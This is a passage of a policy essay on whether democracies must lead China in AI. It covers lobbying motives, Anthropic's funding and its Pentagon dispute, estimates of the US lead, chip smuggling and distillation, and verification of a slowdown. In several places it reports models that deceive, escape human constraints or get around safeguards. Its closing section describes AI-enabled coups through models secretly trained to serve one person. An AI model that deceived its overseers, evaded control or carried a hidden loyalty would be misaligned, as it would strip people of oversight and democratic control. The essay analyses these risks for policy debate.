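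### Does the speaker keep to it when it costs something?

In most of the lobbying record, people use the claim to ask for things they wanted anyway. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who says that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain directly from it, through investments or looser regulation. OpenAI's submission is the best example. It names China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, brings up China in every policy proposal. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws on the grounds that China could benefit from the burden on American companies. It asked for public support for data centers because investors' money would otherwise go to Chinese-backed projects, and for faster government purchasing because China was adopting AI quickly. It also said the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data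 while American ones could not rely on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In October OpenAI made a similar comparison about electricity, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51.

The Internet Governance Project (2025) complained that OpenAI preached freedom in its March submission while seeking protection from competition. OpenAI did accept one restriction on its own business, since its proposal would have barred China and a few countries allied with China from American AI. But it counted the rest of the world as the market and wanted the government to help American companies win it.

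The campaign against California's 2024 bill SB 1047 followed the same pattern. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That was at best a large exaggeration. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. These are a blogger's rough figures, and they cover safety proposals in general, but they would have to be very wrong for model testing to end America's lead. In its submission, OpenAI later named SB 1047 as an example of the state rules it wanted Congress to override.

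None of this proves that the speakers were insincere. Lobbyists choose whichever argument will persuade their audience, and in Washington that argument is the need to stay ahead of China. A company that truly feared a Chinese lead might well have written the same submission. But the record shows that these companies gave up nothing by making the claim, so their use of it is poor evidence that they believed it.

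A financial stake can even be evidence of a speaker's sincerity. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He bet on his forecast after publishing it, which suggests that he believes at least the part about AI's growth, though critics see him as profiting from his own warnings. The bet is weaker evidence that he fears China, since the fund would make money from a building boom whatever caused it.

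Anthropic has accepted some costs. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had done this, but he gave no figure for the lost sales. The rule also protects Anthropic's business, because some of the excluded companies build competing products and Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of copying its models. That makes it weaker evidence of principle than a pure loss would be, though Anthropic did turn away customers that its American competitors still served. Platformer reported that in a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also risked government business to keep its limits on domestic surveillance.

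Anthropic's support for export controls proves less, because the controls reduce chipmakers' sales and Anthropic doesn't sell chips. Nvidia does, and according to Phenomenal World (2025), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to let it sell its H20 chip in China, arguing that America is better off if China depends on American designs. An industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tighter controls. Each company's view of what America needs matches what the company would like to sell. That would be a strange coincidence if they had all reasoned from the national interest alone, but it doesn't show which of them is right about chips.

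Anthropic's hardest test was whether to take money from the Gulf states. The American Bazaar notes that it had earlier refused Saudi money, so it had once given up money to keep to its principle. In July 2025 a leaked memo showed Amodei telling employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that this would "enrich dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He wrote that it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from your success. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he defended the plan in the memo by saying the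 investors would get a narrow, purely financial stake.

The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that MGX, an investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. The stake is probably small. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in the article, supports limits on chip exports to China. But he infers from the Emirati money that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments are more cynical than sincere, because Abu Dhabi uses AI for surveillance much as China does. OpenAI also has ties to Abu Dhabi's government. In May 2025, two months after warning of autocratic AI in its submission, OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati AI company whose chairman is the emirate's intelligence chief.

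Tokson's inference goes too far for one of the three reasons people give for a democratic lead. If the aim is to keep America militarily ahead of China, Gulf money that pays for American models serves it, and Anthropic's 2028 paper says it focuses on the CCP because no other regime is as able to entrench authoritarianism with AI. The anti-authoritarian reason is harder to reconcile with taking Gulf money, since it applies to Emirati dissidents as much as to Chinese ones. The memo also shows that Amodei was willing to compromise on dictators but not to give up Anthropic's place at the frontier, which maksense as a sacrifice for democracy only if democracy needs Anthropic there.

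### Does conduct change when the facts change?

Amodei has publicly changed his mind. Early in 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, he accepted the argument that a slowdown would let China jump ahead. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, citing AI's growing part in its own development and the attacks by OpenAI's agents. He writes that he had not done so earlier because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argues, can deceive and launch cyberattacks, so researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. Amodei behaves like someone with a considered reason, because he names the facts that changed his mind and critics can check them.

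It is less clear how much Anthropic's conduct has changed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf adds that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. That makes the plan easier to adopt, but it also means he has not yet had to choose between safety and either of those advantages.

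He promised to take only one step alone, which was to admit the outside evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors governments place in banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and punishes banks that misbehave, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will want jobs at Anthropic and be reluctant to offend it.

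These objections are good, but they apply to the arrangement as a permanent check, and Amodei wants governments to impose it on the other companies too. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed rules that would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. If a government adopted this proposal, it would meet part of Karpf's complaint. Meanwhile, Anthropic risks embarrassment by making a promise that a purely cynical company would avoid, though the promise can't show whether Anthropic would stop training a model because an evaluator told it to.

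The federal government kept the claim but dropped one of the beliefs behind it. Under President Biden, officials restricted chip exports partly because they thought the first country to reach AGI might gain irreversible dominance. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, which removes much of the reason to restrict China's access to chips. They still spoke of a race, but winning now meant getting the world to use American technology. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said the competition justified repealing Biden's executive order on AI. The change does not necessarily show bad faith, because different people were in charge and a person can favor American dominance without believing in AGI. But it shows that the claim "we must beat China" can remain in use after officials no longer share the fear that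 first made it persuasive.

### Would the speaker accept it from a rival?

Chinese officials do not accept this appeal from Americans. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits a slowdown would eventually require China's cooperation, yet asks Washington to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. State media in China have their own interests, but Xiang describes the essay correctly. Chinese readers have reason to be wary when someone who plans to stay ahead of them asks them to slow down.

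Suppose a developer in Beijing said China must lead in AI, whatever the risks of haste, because an American lead would be worse. Anthropic would certainly reject this. Whether that makes it inconsistent depends on which of its own reasons it relies on. A pure national security argument would make it inconsistent, since any country that fears another can use the same argument. The argument about authoritarian rule can be consistent. If it is true that people can vote out an American government and can't vote out the CCP, an American may reject the Chinese version without hypocrisy. He then has to accept the argument's other implications, for instance that if America stopped being a democracy, it would be better for another democracy to lead.

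Few people in China seem to make the strongest form of the mirror-image claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. The milder argument that regulation will make a country fall behind appears in both countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds it powerful in American politics and describes a comparable, though not identical, dynamic in Beijing. Each government can therefore justify moving fast by pointing to the other.

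The test also applies to disputes between Americans. Anthropic had warned about China for years when Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, used that warning against the company and sided with Trump. Amodei did not drop his proposal, and in November he asked for laws to slow frontier AI development. This counts in his favor, because he kept to his view of the danger even after the leadership claim had become an argument against him.

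Amodei would find it harder to answer Nvidia. Huang could quote the 2025 memo back to him and say that a chipmaker, too, can hardly run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Amodei could reply that an investor receives only a share of the profits, while a chip buyer receives the means to build dangerous AI. That reply works for MGX's money but less well for its other dealings with Anthropic, since The Intercept found internet records suggesting that staff at both MGX and G42 can use Claude.

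## Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The leadership claim assumes that if democracies slowed down alone, an authoritarian state would take the lead. That state would be China, since no other authoritarian state has developers near the frontier. Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. If those estimates are roughly right, the United States could probably delay by a few months and stay ahead, but probably not by two years unless China slowed down too.

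### How far ahead is the United States?

The most careful public estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. In April, it examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two scores and is 50% when they are equal. CAISI fitted the scores to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. V4 Pro's ability score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

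V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it included some that aren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. The gap also varied by subject. V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. It scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 at rewriting programs in another programming language, and 32 against 71 on hacking puzzles. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and different weights would change the estimated gap in months. It also compared only released models, and developers in both countries may have better unreleased ones.

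In July the gap seemed to close. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the common view that China was six to eight months behind. But the coding result came from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. People can prefer a model's web pages even if it fails at long, difficult jobs.

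K3 did much worse when British and American government testers gave it such jobs. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, and K3 did so with none. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), took these results to mean that China was about six months behind in hacking, and put it six to eight months behind overall. But the gap has narrowed since early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British institute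 had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

The autumn's estimates were no more precise. The Center for a New American Security, in *Red Lines* (2026), put the lead at 3 to 12 months. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported that Western experts generally estimate it at around six months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. That figure measures scores, not time, and on an easy test three points can separate models many months apart, as they did in CAISI's mathematics contest. By late November the gap may have been widening again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models could fall up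 to nine months behind because of export controls, China's own chips and a crackdown on copying.

### Chips and copying

Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much of it as Nvidia this year, but that compares two companies, not two countries. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, which adds to the American advantage, while Chinese developers use some of Nvidia's, which reduces it. According to another study Anthropic cites, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the US government tightened its controls.

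A slowdown in research would leave most of that advantage in place, as Parrack pointed out. A company that trained its next model more slowly would still own its data centers. It would lose something, because chips are also used for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI does more of the research. But chips can reach China no matter how fast American companies work. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their remote use. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. If these reports are right, a government worried about its lead could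 protect much of it by enforcing or amending its chip rules, whether or not research slowed down.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, or training on their answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. McGuire adds that K3 often introduces itself as Claude. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, since K3 could have picked up the name from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet. The accusers have their own reasons for making the charge, but all three leading American developers and the White House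 have made it.

If copying matters this much, an American slowdown would slow China too. During a pause, Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models until they had nearly caught up, but then they would have to advance on their own, with fewer chips. So copying helps more with catching up than with overtaking, and the last months of a lead may be harder to erase than the first. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. McGuire says that distillation reproduces only part of the training process, and Chinese developers have talented researchers who already do the rest.

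### What is Beijing trying to do?

Chinese AI policy mostly concerns the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the AI+ initiative to put AI into industry, science, health care and government, with a target of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this program. It mentions general AI only briefly, as something China should explore ways to develop. Even that mention may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* points out that *tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general" here, suggests wide use and lacks the sweeping ambition of "AGI".

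Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the plan's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI, for superintelligence.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution both stress that Chinese policy is largely about spreading AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and thinks Americans largely invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The Ideas Letter suggests that Beijing has these priorities because around 300 million Chinese people live on less than $8.30 a day, so the government badly needs growth.

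Anthropic and US officials see the same policies as part of a bid for power. Anthropic says that the CCP is highly motivated to lead in AI, has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It argues that AI+ could even win the contest for China, because faster adoption could outweigh slightly weaker models. The House committee treats China's free models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter".

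These readings conflict less than they appear to. The plans are good evidence that the Chinese government is not now staking everything on superintelligence, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it thought an American company was about to build it. The Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner uses to show the value of a technological lead, persuaded China's leaders that their army was decades behind, and they ordered its modernization. An American lead in AI could likewise persuade them to try to catch up.

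Chinese companies would keep improving their models even if their government cared only about factories, and they would eventually pass an American industry that stopped improving its own. Beijing's intentions therefore matter less to who would lead after a slowdown than to whether China would speed up during an American pause or agree to pause as well.

### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival's speed before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961 American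 satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. By then Kennedy had already sped up the American missile program. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for being behind.

Analysts know more about Chinese AI today than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1958, because anyone can download a Chinese open model and test it. Their forecasts of what China will build next, and why, are much less reliable, and forecasts of this kind went wrong after Sputnik. Analysts can also underestimate a rival. In 1949, a few weeks after the Soviets had secretly tested an atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that they would most probably have their first one in 1953. The missile gap is therefore a reason to check alarming claims about a rival, but it doesn't show that China is harmless.

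### Amodei's rule

Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as they can while keeping their lead over China, according to Chen (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which cites Reuters. Bauschard states this limit in terms of time, saying they can slow down by no more than the length of their lead.

Suppose the lead is nine months, at the top of the recent estimates, and American developers accept a delay of six months, either by stopping work for that long or by working at half speed for a year. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks to three months. But their pace might change. In general, the remaining lead is L − r × d, where L is the original lead in months, d is the delay in months, and r is the rival's speed during the delay as a share of its normal speed.

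| What Chinese developers do during a six-month delay | Months they gain | Lead left from nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their normal pace (r = 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Slow by a third because they have less to copy (r = 2/3) | 4 | 5 |
| Speed up by half because they see an opening (r = 1.5) | 9 | 0 |

The size of the starting lead matters just as much. If the true lead were four months, the same delay at a normal Chinese pace would put China two months ahead. Since the published estimates differ by more than that, a government following the rule strictly would have to leave a large margin for error. When AI speeds up its own development, a lead of the same number of months also means a larger difference in what the models can do.

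The rule also gives Amodei less time than he wants. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. On recent estimates, the lead would allow a delay of less than a year. The rest has to come from a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, which explains why his plan includes both tighter export controls and talks with Beijing.

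### What is a lead for?

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", since a country well ahead has time to be careful. The lead improves safety only if the country is willing to use some of that time. If a government never intends to do so, its lead may still serve national security or democratic values, but its officials can't also justify it as a safety measure.

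There are sound reasons not to use up the whole lead at once by slowing down now. Each month of lead can be used only once, and a month may be worth more just before a dangerous new system appears than it is now, when researchers would have less to study. But the same reasoning can justify waiting forever, because there will always be a more dangerous system to come. Anyone who wants to save the lead should therefore say in advance what would make them use it, such as a failed safety test or a model that hides its aims from its developers. Amodei has at least said that the time to use it has come, while Trump has treated the lead purely as something to keep.

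### Does a race defeat its own aim?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a country racing to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from what supporters of a race already believe, that superintelligence will give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that both governments know this. The country that is behind then has good reason to sabotage the leader's project, or to attack, before it is left at the leader's mercy. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case no country has won. Katzke and Futerman add that so much power in one project would threaten democracy at home. A government that races to make its people safe therefore exposes them to war and to loss of control, and the danger of war is greater the more decisive it expects the advantage to be.

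Some writers fear something like this could begin well before superintelligence. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* also predicts that a cornered China would look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

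Katzke and Futerman also think that the two governments face a trust dilemma, not the prisoner's dilemma usually used to describe the race. In their view, each would rather that both held back than win a race that might start a war or kill everyone, and each races only because it expects the other to. Reassurance could then be enough to make both hold back. It would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du still describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026).

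Defenders of the leadership claim can reply that this shows only that an agreement would be better than a race. If no agreement is available, a country may still have to choose between racing and falling behind, and falling behind could be worse. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it has a duty to find out whether an agreement is available, and a government that refuses to talk hasn't done so.

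Those who want democracies to lead can also deny that they want a close race. Anthropic says that developers cut corners when they are nearly level, and that a lead of one or two years would relieve the pressure. That is plausible for the leader's own engineers, but it doesn't address the fear of attack, since the country two years behind has the most to fear from the leader.

Another reply is that Beijing has no motive to attack because it doesn't believe superintelligence is near. That may well be true at present, but then China isn't racing to build superintelligence either, and the United States has less need to hurry. If Beijing comes to believe superintelligence is near, the danger of sabotage rises, but so does China's interest in an agreement that would stop the Americans from building it first.

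### Could the two countries agree?

Amodei's September call for a slowdown met suspicion in both Washington and Beijing. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Trump thought the proposal would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. Both are unlikely to be right. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance.

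The Washington summit later that month produced the incident alerts but didn't persuade Trump to work with China on safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. That accord could make American companies more careful, but it can't bind anyone in China.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. None of these promises would slow the development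 of AI, but they do show that Trump's refusal in the autumn was not total.

Chinese views may be changing too. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, thought that Beijing's rejection reflected the rivalry of the moment and might soften as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that at least some people in Beijing would understand why a limit might be needed, though it is not policy, and officials can worry about a danger while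 still wanting to reach the technology first, as American officials do.

Before he changed his mind about slowing down, Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that without very strong evidence of danger, both countries would rationally keep pushing the technology forward because it was worth so much to their economies and armies. He now thinks such evidence exists. In November he praised the incident hotline and again called for coordination with China, while "holding the line" on export controls. These aims conflict to some extent, because controls lengthen America's lead and China has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Anthropic argues that America bargains best from far ahead. That may be true, but America could also offer to relax some controls in return for a verified limit, which it can do only if it has controls in place.

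Any limit would need to be checked, which is difficult both technically and politically. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". American companies have not yet agreed whether a limit should apply to what models can do, the computing power that goes into them, or how companies divide that power between research and serving customers. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company. That could work in San Francisco, but it is hard to imagine the CCP giving foreigners such access to DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese inspectors read Anthropic's code.

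Chips are easier to inspect than code. They sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count them, much as governments once used satellites to count missile silos. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Smugglers who can get around export controls could also supply an undeclared data center.

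Zhang and Du conclude that the two governments should start with cooperation that needs neither trust nor a slower pace, such as containing AI-driven cyberattacks before they spread to other countries. The incident alerts are of this kind. They wouldn't give Amodei his year or two, but each side would get some practice at judging whether the other reports honestly.

Imperfect verification can also be useful. If inspectors would discover cheating within three months, a country with a nine-month lead could accept a limit and still be ahead when it found out, but a country with a two-month lead might not be. The present American lead would therefore make a limit less risky for the United States to accept, provided it did so while still ahead.

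## Would a lead held by a democracy stay under democratic control?

Companies, not governments, have built all the leading American AI models. People who say that democracy leads in AI therefore assume that the state can control those companies, that elected officials with limited powers control the state, and that those officials would use the lead in ways that are good for people who can't vote in their elections. If any of these assumptions is false, so is much of premise 4 of the leadership claim, that democracies would use a lead better than an authoritarian state.

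### From the company to the state

Amodei, quoted in Axios, considers AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments because they own the data centers, understand the models best and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. Whether a government can overrule these companies therefore matters, and in 2026 the US government twice tried to overrule Anthropic.

The first dispute was about surveillance and war. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use it for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, ordered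 his staff to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the two limits. If Amodei refused, the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from everyone who worked with the department, or it might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors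 from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but had no good reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label based on a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

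The judges also addressed different aspects of who controls an AI model. Lin found that Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. The appeals court considered later versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The department needs updates, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Both points are correct, because the government controls the model it already has but depends on the company to shape the versions it will want later.

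The government also has a democratic argument, since Americans elected Trump, not Amodei. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei agrees that the military makes military decisions. But a supplier doesn't take over those decisions by refusing to sell its product for one purpose, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The refusal would amount to a veto only if no other company had a model as good, which is one reason a democracy shouldn't let its lead depend on a single company.

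The word "lawful" doesn't settle much either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei says some of it is legal. Agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Congress could close this gap with a statute, but until it does, Americans have to rely on a company's contract or a cabinet secretary's word.

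The second dispute lasted 18 days. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company thought the flaw was minor and found that rival models could do the same things. A senior official blamed the order on the company's response to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The department ended the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated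 export controls*).

So the American government can stop a frontier developer within a day, but this doesn't show that voters or their representatives had any control over the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The legal theory was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had said in three earlier opinions that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to cover such access.

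Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process. The administration has since created a framework for reviewing new models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reports that the administration had still not released it to the public in October. The June order moved power from a company to a few officials, and outsiders could not check how those officials used it.

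### From the state to limited government

Constitutions formally limit rulers, but rulers are also limited by their need for people to carry out their orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got past them and voted down his decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, partly credited this to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

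Obedient machines would carry out orders that soldiers and officials might deliberately delay. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner raise this worry about dictatorships, and *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends it to democracies. A president and his aides, some generals, or the executives of an AI company might no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

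Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways democratic control could be lost. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally, even against the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly, and that loyalty could pass to later models as AI does more of the work of building its successors. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the best system and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design, with nobody else able to match them.

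Exclusive access to the most capable AI is a problem for the leadership claim. Supporters of the claim want a long lead over China, but that lead belongs first to whichever company or agency has the model. If one American project is two years ahead of China and a year ahead of every other American project, it also has much more capable AI than the courts, Congress and the police. A race encourages secrecy, which leaves fewer people able to notice that something is wrong.

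This is still a forecast, since no army can yet do without people, and building a robot army would require factories and take years. Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers because much of their work already happens on computers. If AI replaced some of them, a president who wanted to misuse tax records or immigration files would need fewer civil servants willing to help.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, allow audits for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another. The appeals court's ruling may discourage developers from training models to refuse. On the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk because it is able to make its product withhold a function, whatever its motive, and a model that refuses some orders does withhold a function. The department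 asked only for lawful uses, so refusing plainly illegal orders ought to be acceptable, but the department would be the first to judge what was illegal. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

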